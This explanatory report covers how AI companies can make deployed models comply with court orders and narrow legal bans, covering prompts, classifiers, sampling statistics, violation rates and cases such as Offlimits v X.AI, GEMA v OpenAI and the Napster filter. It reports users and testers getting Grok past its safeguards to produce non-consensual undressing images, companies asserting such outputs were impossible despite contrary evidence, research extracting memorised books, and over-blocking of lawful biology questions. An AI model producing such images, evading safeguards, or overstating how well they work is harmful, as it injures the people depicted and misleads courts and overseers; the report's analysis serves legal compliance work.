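# Making deployed AI models comply with court orders and narrow legal prohibitions

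## What a deployed model is made of and what an order asks of it

Courts and regulators have begun to order AI companies to stop their models from producing particular outputs, such as song lyrics and images of real people undressed. A court does this by injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties. Some statutes forbid a narrow kind of output directly. The prohibited output is the text, claim, image or kind of content that the order or law forbids.

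Making a language model comply with an order is harder than taking down a web page, which its owner can delete. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer has adjusted by training on text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can locate one piece of information among those numbers and delete it cleanly, like a database record. People also use the model only as part of a larger system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An order against an output applies to whatever the whole system produces, so the company can act on several parts of it.

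### One request from start to finish

When a user asks a chatbot for the words of a well-known song, the model also receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The operator, the company that runs the service, writes this prompt and can change it without changing the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes the core prompt for its consumer apps, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the version of 1 September 2026. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared that version with its predecessor and found a new section that forbids reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books, even a chorus or a last line, with an exception for songs and poems first published before 1929.

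The request may then pass through a classifier, a trained model that scores requests or responses and blocks those that score above a threshold. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen biology questions. When a request triggers one, Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answers in place of Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The operator can retrain a classifier, move its threshold, or change what happens to a blocked request.

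If the request gets through, software splits the system prompt and the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. The model uses this input and its weights to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The developer can intervene here by changing the weights. It can train the model further to make refusals more likely. It can try unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Or it can resort to retraining, which means training the model again without that material.

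The software then picks one token at random, with the odds set by the scores, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. The operator decides how random the choice of token is.

Many services also let the model call tools while writing a reply. With web search, software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. The reply can then include lyrics that the weights do not contain, copied from any site that prints them, so the operator may also have to restrict which pages the tool can open or what the model may copy from them.

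Software outside the model may check the finished text once more before the user sees it. This can be a filter, which compares the text with a stored list and blocks matches, or a classifier. Both need some record of what they should block. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company that had removed every trace of Spiderman from its model would probably still need Spiderman material somewhere in the system to recognise him in an output.

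They also distinguish two aims that people often confuse. Removal takes the effect of certain training data out of the weights, while suppression keeps certain content out of the outputs. An order not to display a lyric calls for suppression, which any of the interventions above might achieve. An order to delete training data calls for removal, which no prompt or filter can achieve. Removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model trained without certain data may still generate something that resembles it.

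### Outputs as random draws

The random choice of tokens has a precise form. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, write the probability of a next token z as

P(z) = e^(y(z)/T) / Σ e^(y(v)/T)

where y(z) is the model's score for z, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and T is a setting known as the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 0. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 88%. At T = 0.5 it has 98%, and at T = 2 it has 73%. As T approaches zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, a method that researchers call greedy sampling. At any higher temperature every token keeps some chance, however small, unless the operator also cuts off the low-scoring ones.

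A whole passage therefore has a probability too. In one example, Hayes and colleagues gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. Greedy sampling did not produce the next 50, because at one position the correct token had only the second-highest score. A tester who ran only that test would have reported that the model did not reproduce the text. Random sampling from the 40 top-scoring tokens at each step reproduced them with a probability of 16.2% per try. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which for this passage is about 65% after six tries and 97% after twenty.

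Setting the temperature to zero still leaves some variation in a model's replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies varied because the load on the server changed how many requests it processed together, which affected the order in which it added numbers and therefore the rounding. The researchers removed the variation by rewriting the arithmetic, which made the model somewhat slower. An operator could do the same, but that would fix the reply only for one exact wording of a request, and users word their requests in many different ways.

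Rare outputs turn up when people ask often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. An automatic judge scored the responses, and its mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 tries, so the true figure may be lower. The share rose with repeated sampling in all five models. Innocent rewording of a request could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

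"The model no longer outputs X" is a claim about the probability of X over some range of requests and under some settings. The closest thing to an exception is a filter that can block one exact string every time, though a version with one word changed may pass.

### From a rate to a number of violations

The useful measure is the violation rate, which is the share of responses, over a stated set of requests, that contain a prohibited output. The expected number of violations is this rate multiplied by the number of relevant requests. If one response in 10,000 contains the forbidden lyric, and users send 50,000 requests a day that might elicit it, the service will produce about five violations a day. If the responses are independent, a day without a violation will occur about once every five months.

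The stated set of requests matters as much as the violation rate. If the same service handles 50 million requests a day in all, its violation rate over all of them is one in 10 million, which sounds far better but describes the same five violations. Small tests mislead in a similar way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

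### Stored text and fresh invention

Some prohibited outputs are training text that the model has memorised, meaning that the text is stored in the model's weights and the model can reproduce it more or less whole. Developers do not train a model to memorise particular texts. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that memorised examples go through the same training as the rest. They add that imitating an artist's style does not count as memorisation.

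Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs and means that the model generates the memorised text. Not all memorised text is extractable. Researchers mostly infer memorisation from extraction, and they accept a match as evidence only if it is too long to be explained by chance. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may be a stock phrase, or the prompt may have supplied the words, as when a user quotes the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and tells a chatbot to repeat it. Cooper describes the near-verbatim extraction of that entire novel from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long parts of copyrighted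 books from four commercial models.

The 37-word minimum is a standard for scientifically proving memorisation, and it does not determine what a court order forbids. Displaying a twelve-word chorus may breach an order that names the song, even though the chorus is too short to prove memorisation.

A model can make a false claim about a person that appears nowhere in its training data, so there is no source text to delete. For example, a model asked about a little-known accountant may produce a conviction, a court and a year because each is a plausible continuation of the words before it. Developers call such false statements hallucinations. Bogen and colleagues note that a model may still generate a phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general, even after a developer removes every training document that contains it. A model can also memorise a false claim, such as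 an old newspaper error, and the output alone may not show whether a claim was memorised or hallucinated.

### Four kinds of prohibited output

Prohibited outputs fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in how well software can recognise them.

- A fixed text, such as a lyric or a page of a novel, is the easiest, because the operator can keep a copy and compare.
- A claim about a person has no fixed wording, so a check must catch the same accusation in any phrasing and still let through a sentence that denies it.
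- A protected character or a real person's likeness is a matter of resemblance, for which no formula exists.
- A category of content, such as undressed images of real people, has no complete list of members, and lawful material lies close to its edge.

A model can produce a character without being given its name or trained on its source images. The Claude prompt that Willison examined includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model is supposed to recognise Sonic from the description and decline. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It still drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, because the training set included people's own photographs of him.

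The boundary of a prohibited category is hard to draw. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A crude rule against toxins would block that work. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting that many of them would be harmless. In August 2026 it redrew the boundary, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own tests.

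### Four tests for a compliance measure

A measure must suppress the prohibited output, keeping the violation rate low across the requests people actually send, including reworded ones. It must also spare lawful use. Collateral loss is the lawful and useful behaviour that a measure removes or degrades, and the part that comes from refusing or censoring lawful requests is called over-blocking. These two requirements conflict. Bogen and colleagues think that suppression broad enough to catch every depiction of Spiderman would probably also catch parodies of him and other superheroes in similar colours.

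The measure must also survive model updates, because developers keep changing their systems after release and rules can disappear in the process. The revision of Claude's published prompt that added the ban on lyrics also dropped a passage on ending abusive conversations. When Willison asked the new model about that passage, it described further instructions that the software adds for particular tools and features, which Anthropic has not published. Readers of the published prompt therefore could not tell whether the rule had been removed or moved into those instructions.

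That affects the last test, that an outsider can check the result. Even published experiments may not settle the matter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models, after additional training, reproduced up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. It counted matches as short as five words and pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper considers that procedure invalid but accepts that some of the longer matches are genuine. Cooper made the criticism public after prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in court.

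## Orders and prohibitions issued so far

Courts have ordered AI companies to suppress song lyrics, a false claim, a television character and images that undress real people. The record of the case about undressing, *Offlimits v X.AI*, shows in unusual detail what the company said it had done and why the judge found that insufficient.

### Offlimits v X.AI

Offlimits is a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse. It sued xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and the American and Irish companies that run the social network X. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), Elon Musk announced around 29 December 2025 that X users could edit pictures on the platform with Grok. The non-profit Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared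 to show children.

The companies reported that they had extra safeguards against sexualised images of children from about 4 January 2026, including input filters that reject certain classes of request. Around 9 January they limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but two days later the Guardian reported that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping down to bikinis. The companies said that stricter safeguards had applied worldwide since 20 January.

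On 4 February, Offlimits demanded that the companies stop, and then went to court. In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children. The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said its own tests had produced both kinds of image. The lawyers asked for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results so that the companies could investigate.

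That same day Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made the video without checking whether the man had consented. Offlimits also generated pictures of a fictional girl it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised but contained no explicit nudity. The judge did not decide whether it was illegal, because a fictional person's age cannot be established. Offlimits sent its examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

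The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok inside X had refused them. The judge did not think this removed the doubt. The random choice of tokens described earlier is a reason to agree, because if Grok complied with such a prompt one time in ten, a single repeat would still meet a refusal nine times in ten. The companies could also have changed the system after 9 March. People can also reach the model outside X, and the judge noticed that the January measures covered Grok inside X and the Grok website but apparently not the standalone app.

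On images of children, the companies said they had not tested prompts that state an age under 18, because the law prohibits such testing. The judge found this hard to reconcile with their firmest claim, that Grok could not generate such images, which they had no test results of their own to support.

The companies also argued that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge pointed out that this contradicted their claim that the images were impossible to generate. The argument is sound for a system with random outputs, but the companies had not offered the court a low, measured violation rate. One video was enough to refute their claim of impossibility, though it does not show how often Grok complied with such requests, and the judge did not try to estimate that. In these interim proceedings it was enough that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards and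 that the companies had not shown them to work.

The companies' final defence was that users make the images and merely use Grok as a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and so is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also reads the decision as requiring the companies to prevent unlawful outputs even though other people write the prompts.

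### What the Amsterdam order requires

The judgment of 26 March 2026 imposes two prohibitions on xAI. First, xAI may not generate or distribute sexual imagery through a function that shows people who live in the Netherlands "partially or wholly undressed without having given their express consent". Second, it may not produce, distribute, offer, display or possess in the Netherlands any imagery that counts as child pornography under Dutch law.

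X's Irish company may not offer Grok on the platform while xAI is violating either prohibition. This ban applies to the American company only while xAI is violating the prohibition on undressed images, because the judge had no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional people distributed outside the Netherlands.

The judge let xAI choose how to comply, whether through prompts, classifiers, retraining or anything else, but xAI must confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. The X companies have a similar duty. The judgment does not list the evidence the letter must contain. xAI argued that it had already explained its measures, but the judge found that explanation insufficient, so another description of safeguards alone would probably not be enough.

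Each of the three defendants must pay a penalty of €100,000 for every day, or part of a day, on which it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The judge reasoned that if the companies had made the images impossible to generate, as they claimed, they would never have to pay. Neither side appears to have announced an appeal, and no penalty payment is publicly known.

Complying narrowly with the prohibition is difficult because a classifier can detect nudity in a picture, but not whether the person shown consented or where they live. xAI could ask users for proof of both, or it could stop Grok from undressing anyone. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where victims live, xAI is no longer allowed to offer the undressing function anywhere. Karlijn Han, a lawyer for the foundation, told Tech Policy Press the same. If that is right, xAI must also block pictures of consenting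 adults in countries that allow them.

Others are seeking similar rules. On the day of the judgment, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without consent (The Brussels Times, *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, 2026). In Britain, Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026).

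### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota legislators addressed the same outputs with a statutory ban, which passed by 197 votes to one and took effect on 1 August 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudifying" as altering or generating a picture or video so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only results realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it, or from nudifying images for them.

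The statute exempts services that require technical skill from the user, which it defines as substantial skill and judgment by a human creator in shaping the output. This exemption would probably cover conventional photo-editing software, but it would not cover a chatbot that digitally undresses someone in response to one typed sentence.

The definition contains no exception for consent. That makes the rule simpler to build into software than the Amsterdam order, because a classifier needs to judge only what the two pictures show and whether the person is identifiable. However, the ban can also cover a picture the person wanted, an objection xAI raised in its lawsuit against the state. xAI also objected that the law could hold a provider responsible for images users create even when the provider has safeguards. The text has no exemption for a company that did its best to prevent such images.

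The penalties also work differently. Minnesota's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the statute sets no overall limit. The people depicted can sue separately for up to three times their actual damages, for punitive damages and for an injunction. If a service produced five prohibited images a day, a defendant would owe €100,000 a day under the Dutch order until it reached the order's limit. In Minnesota it could owe up to $2.5 million a day if each image counts as one use. Reducing the violations to one image a day would cut the Minnesota maximum to $500,000 a day but leave the Dutch penalty unchanged, because the Dutch daily amount is fixed.

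### What xAI changed, and what happened in court

xAI said that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and given its image tool, Grok Imagine, restrictions specific to the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. It also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%. The company had announced a similar approach in January, when it promised to block edits of real people into revealing clothing wherever local law forbids them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

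These changes are hard to reconcile with xAI's account of its existing safeguards. Its usage rules already forbade nudifying real people everywhere, and on appeal it described "rigorous protections" against such images. If those protections worked, there was little left to disable in Minnesota. The general safeguards may have let many prohibited images through, or xAI, facing large fines, may have over-blocked by refusing requests that were only close to the line. The 10% figure fits both explanations because it counts how many more prompts xAI moderated, not how many of them would have produced a prohibited image. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines.

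xAI's attempts to stop the law turned mostly on timing. It sued on 27 July, almost three months after the governor signed the law, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on 31 July, because such a delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. Donovan Frank, the federal district judge in the case, then refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

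Frank did not decide whether the law violates the constitutional protection of free speech (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). A few days later, the judge also declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

On 2 October, however, the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted xAI an injunction that puts the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had been in force for about two months, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is constitutional. Meanwhile, xAI has begun to sue users who, it alleges, evade Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent. These lawsuits may deter some users, but they also show that xAI believes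 people have got past its safeguards.

### Song lyrics in Munich and California

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court made an order about song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI* that reaches further into the model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, showed that simple requests led ChatGPT to give out lyrics by nine well-known German authors, including those of the pop hit "Atemlos".

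OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The court rejected both arguments. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, considered the matches too long and complex to be chance, and concluded that the models had memorised the songs.

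The court then held that memorising the lyrics in the model's weights is a reproduction under copyright law, as is displaying them to users. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. In the court's view, this exception covers copies a developer makes to prepare and analyse training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

A filter could suppress the nine authors' lyrics, but if the copies in the weights are unlawful, OpenAI would also have to remove them by unlearning or retraining, obtain a licence, or withdraw the models. The court refused OpenAI's request for a six-month transition period. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

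The terms in *Concord v Anthropic* are narrower, and both sides agreed to them. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced their lyrics. In January 2025 a federal judge in California approved terms that require Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against such outputs and apply similar ones to new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails fail, they can notify the company, which must investigate and respond.

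The agreement thus covers model updates, which a one-off order can miss, but it doesn't specify an acceptable violation rate or a standard test. To show that a change made the guardrails materially less effective, the publishers would need to know how well the guardrails worked before, and Anthropic has much of that information. The agreement also doesn't require changes to the model's weights, so Anthropic can comply by using prompts and filters.

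### A false claim and a television character

In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction barring xAI from spreading a false claim about Campact, a German campaigning organisation. Grok had posted on X that tax money helps to fund Campact, which says it is funded by donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it came from the company's account.

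xAI could comply by making Grok refuse all questions about Campact's finances. That would keep the violation rate very low, but it would also block correct answers, including the answer that donations fund the organisation. A more precise measure would supply Grok with the correct facts whenever the subject comes up. It would spare more lawful use, but it would depend on the model following those facts every time.

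The Guangzhou Internet Court gave more detail than the European courts about how a company should comply. Its case, decided in February 2024, concerned Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The defendant ran a website that generated pictures through another company's model, and users who asked for Ultraman received recognisable copies. The court ordered the defendant to stop ordinary prompts related to Ultraman from producing infringing pictures, using measures such as keyword filtering. It also awarded the Chinese licensee 10,000 yuan.

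This standard is less strict than the one in Amsterdam. It covers what users get from ordinary prompts, so a picture obtained through an elaborate workaround may not count as a breach. A tester could measure a violation rate by entering typical requests for Ultraman and counting the infringing pictures. Keyword filtering alone might still not meet the standard, since users can describe the character without naming it.

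The licensee also wanted the defendant to delete Ultraman material from the training data. The court refused, because the defendant had not trained the model and had only bought access to it. The company that runs a service can block requests and outputs, but it often cannot change the weights.

In a second Ultraman case, from Hangzhou, users had uploaded pictures of the character to a platform and trained small add-on models on them, which other people could use to generate more pictures of him. The court held the platform liable for assisting infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024. The most direct remedy was to take down the add-on models, which a keyword filter on prompts would not have done.

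### Requests that courts refused

The publishers in *Concord v Anthropic* also asked for an order barring Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. The judge refused in March 2025 because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and their request covered a large and growing body of songs without clearly defining it. The agreement on outputs stayed in place. A developer can check outputs against the lyrics of a named song, but it can hardly keep an undefined collection out of its training data.

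The Delhi High Court refused to issue an interim order against ChatGPT in July 2026. The Indian news agency ANI had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles for training and over invented news stories that ChatGPT attributed to the agency. Early in the case, OpenAI told the court that it had blocklisted ANI's website to keep the site's pages out of later training. Such a blocklist does not change models that OpenAI has already trained, so they can still attribute invented stories to ANI.

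## How courts judge partial compliance

A company must still answer for the violations that a mostly effective measure fails to prevent. Courts have rarely had to decide how many violations to allow an AI company. The best guide is how they have treated file-sharing services, search engines and app stores under similar orders.

### Specific orders and contempt in the United States

In common-law countries, a court that finds a party disobeyed its order holds that party in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force obedience or compensate the other side, often through fines that grow until the party complies.

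An American court looks first at the wording of the order. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. An order telling an AI company not to infringe the publishers' copyrights would probably fail this test, because it repeats the law and doesn't identify what engineers should block. An order against displaying the lyrics of 500 listed songs would probably pass. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.*, appeals judge Smith (2025) held that a trial court barring Apple from prohibiting links to outside payment pages did not have to list every design that might have that effect.

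The party alleging contempt must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is stricter than the usual civil one, under which a claim must be more likely true than not, but less strict than the criminal one. One well-documented chatbot reply containing a listed lyric could be enough to prove that the output occurred.

The parties then argue over the company's efforts to comply. Smith defines civil contempt as disobeying an order by failing to take "all reasonable steps within the party's power to comply". In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, substantial compliance is a defence, and a few technical violations do not defeat it if the party made every reasonable effort to comply. Once the accuser has proved a breach, the accused must show why it could not comply.

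An honest belief that one is complying is no defence if the belief is unreasonable. Courts make a narrow exception for a party that acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of the order, but evidence of bad faith can defeat that defence.

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold for compliance. A company with a violation rate of one in a million could still be in contempt if it ignored a cheap fix that would have cut the rate tenfold.

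### Napster's 99.4%

The most severe test of a good filter came in the case against Napster, a service that let people copy music files from one another's computers. The files stayed on users' computers, but Napster ran a central index of the file names. In March 2001, Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in California, ordered Napster to block the record companies' songs.

The companies first had to notify Napster of each work, giving the artist, the title, proof of ownership and the name of at least one file containing it. Napster then had three days to start blocking. The order, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, also required both sides to use "reasonable measures in identifying variations" of file names and spellings. The duty therefore covered equivalent outputs, which the law treats as the same as the one named in an order despite differences in form.

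Napster's first filter compared file names with a list, so users could evade it by renaming their files. In a compliance report that month, Napster (2001) told the court that it had entered about 26,000 pairs of artist and title, along with variants. In its third report, Napster (2001) said that the number of files listed per user had dropped by more than half in less than three weeks. The drop shows that the filter removed many files, but not how many of the songs it missed or how many lawful files it removed.

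Napster replaced its file-name filter with audio fingerprinting, which compares the sound of a recording with stored samples. The company switched off file transfers while it installed the new system. According to Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?*, the filter was 99.4% effective by the time of a hearing on 11 July 2001. Napster's lawyer put the error rate at only 0.02%, citing music-industry monitors who had found 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files.

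The two figures probably have different denominators, which would explain why they look inconsistent. The 0.02% is a share of all files, including those that no one had asked Napster to block. If both figures describe the same sample, about 29,000 files contained protected songs and the filter missed 174 of them, or 0.6%.

Napster's lawyer said that engineers would never get the number of unauthorised songs down to zero. The record companies' lawyer answered that even one could reach millions of people. Judge Patel said "The standard is, to get it down to zero," and told Napster to keep transfers switched off until it could satisfy the court.

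Napster appealed. The Ninth Circuit suspended the shutdown order during the appeal, but the company did not resume transfers. In *A&M Records v. Napster*, Beezer (2002) upheld the order for the appeals court but interpreted "zero" less strictly than Patel's words suggest. The standard applied only to works of which Napster had received proper notice, and it required Napster to do "everything feasible" to block them. Patel had found that Napster could still improve the filter, which was enough to justify keeping transfers off.

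Beezer also rejected the argument that Napster only had to police its system as it was built. Since the name filter had failed, the trial court could require a better kind of filter. Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002, and the free service never reopened.

Patel ordered the shutdown under a trial court's power to supervise a preliminary injunction and adapt it to new facts, which did not depend on a finding of contempt. A court could likewise order an AI company to install a better classifier or switch off a feature, even if the company avoided contempt with a strong defence of substantial compliance.

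### A milder order against StreamCast

A later file-sharing case, *MGM v Grokster*, ended in a more lenient order. StreamCast distributed a program called Morpheus, which had no central index. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that companies that promote infringement can be liable for it, a California trial court found StreamCast liable and then considered what remedy to order.

CaseBriefsCo's *Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios Inc v Grokster Ltd* recounts the film and music companies' complaints about a filter StreamCast had already built. They said that it checked artists but not titles, missed common misspellings, and had a 100-megabyte limit that let half-hour television shows through. StreamCast replied that it had added popular titles and known misspellings, and would add any names the companies supplied.

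In October 2007 the trial judge, Stephen Wilson, ordered StreamCast to reduce the infringement on Morpheus "as effectively as possible" while preserving the program's core lawful functions. A court-appointed expert would help choose the filter. StreamCast could keep distributing Morpheus if it did this. Like Napster, it had to do the best it could, but Wilson's order also took account of the harm filtering could do to lawful functions.

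A chatbot used mostly for lawful work resembles Morpheus in this respect, and a court that shut it down over a few lyrics would block far more lawful use than infringement. The comparison is much less helpful to a company whose violations come from one separate feature, such as editing photographs of real people, because a court can order that feature switched off and leave the rest running.

### Whether a company can breach the "spirit" of an order

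The Supreme Court is considering how far contempt can reach beyond an order's words. The case began when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its App Store. The resulting injunction barred Apple from prohibiting buttons, links and other messages that direct app users to outside payment pages.

Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them, compared with 30% inside the App Store. Apple knew that processing an outside payment would cost developers more than the three percentage points they saved. It also restricted the wording, design and placement of the links. The trial court found no evidence that any developer had used the links on those terms and held Apple in contempt.

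Smith upheld that finding in December 2025. Apple argued that the injunction did not mention commissions. The appeals court answered that to "prohibit" can mean to hinder severely, and that a party may be in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit even if it obeys its letter. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the winner of a case would have to return for a new order each time the loser found another loophole. But the court sent back the trial judge's total ban on commissions for outside purchases, because in that form it was not a proper sanction for civil contempt.

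The question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) is whether violating an injunction's "spirit" can be contempt when the injunction does not address the conduct, or whether contempt requires an order that "clearly and unambiguously proscribes the precise conduct at issue".

Apple (2026) told the Court that the contempt ruling rests on the spirit rule. Epic disputes that this helps Apple, arguing that Apple plainly tried to get round the order and that Apple's standard would lead to endless "whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government, filed a brief for neither side but also rejected the spirit rule (AppleInsider, *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments*, 2026).

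According to its docket, the U.S. Supreme Court took *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) on 30 June 2026 and will hear argument on 11 January 2027. In August, Justice Kagan refused to suspend the proceedings below, where the Ninth Circuit's rule remains in force for now.

Suppose an order forbids a chatbot to reproduce a named song, and the chatbot prints the lyrics with every tenth word replaced by a synonym. If Apple wins, the songwriter may need an order that expressly covers close variants. Even under the present rule, which lets courts enforce the spirit of an order, contempt would be easier to establish if the company designed its filter to let such versions through than if the model produced one by accident. The trial court applied that rule to Apple because Apple had adopted a "dubiously literal interpretation" designed to evade the order against it.

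### Fault and equivalent outputs in Europe

German courts enforce injunctions under section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure. For each breach, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months, which a company's managers would serve. It must warn of these penalties first, usually in the injunction itself. The fine goes to the state, not the claimant, and a court may treat several closely connected breaches as one.

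The Federal Constitutional Court decided in 1966 that these sanctions require fault, because they are partly punishment. An AI company would therefore owe a fine for its model's prohibited output only if the company had acted intentionally or negligently, for example by ignoring a failure already reported to it.

The standard of care can be demanding. In 2015 the Higher Regional Court in Celle held that a business ordered to remove a statement from its website must also check whether the main search engines still show a stored copy. By the same reasoning, an AI company that blocks a false claim in its chatbot should probably also check its standalone app and search tool.

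A German injunction also covers breaches that are identical in substance to the one the court examined, a doctrine known as *Kerntheorie*, or core theory. If an order forbids the claim that taxes help to fund Campact, saying "public money" instead of "taxes" would probably still breach the order. But in 2007 the Federal Court of Justice refused to extend a ban on one press photograph to similar photographs, because each required a fresh weighing of privacy against press freedom. Images that undress a person seldom need this case-by-case weighing.

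Dutch courts read prohibitions more cautiously. Under a 1964 Supreme Court decision, a general prohibition covers an act only if no one can seriously doubt, given the reasons for the prohibition, that the act is a breach.

EU law further limits court orders against a company that only hosts what others write. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, sued Facebook over a user's post that called her a "corrupt oaf", among other insults. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a national court may order a host to remove identical posts and equivalent ones, whose message is essentially unchanged. The order must identify the elements to look for, such as the person's name, precisely enough that the host can use automated tools and doesn't have to make its own legal assessment.

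That condition is easier to meet for a repeated insult than for a claim about someone's finances, because a keyword search for the claim would also catch sentences that deny it. The limit protects hosts from having to monitor other people's content, so an AI company may not be able to rely on it at all. The Hamburg court, for example, treated Grok's post about Campact as xAI's own statement.

### A penalty for each day of breach

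The Amsterdam order against xAI carries a penalty payment, a sum fixed in advance that is owed for each breach or each day of breach. Under Dutch law, the claimant receives the money, and the penalty is owed even without fault. Because the daily amount is fixed, the total xAI could owe depends on how many days it is in breach.

If violations occur independently, at an average of λ a day, the chance of a day with none is

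P(clean day) = e^(−λ)

The service in the earlier example averages five violations a day, so its chance of a day with no violations is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. For a 95% chance, the daily average λ must be about 0.05, or one violation every 20 days. The company would have to cut its violations by a factor of nearly 100.

The table keeps that example's 50,000 relevant requests a day and applies xAI's penalty of €100,000 to each day with at least one violation.

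| Average violations per day | Violation rate | Clean days | Expected penalty over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | €9.9 million |
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 37% | €6.3 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 61% | €3.9 million |
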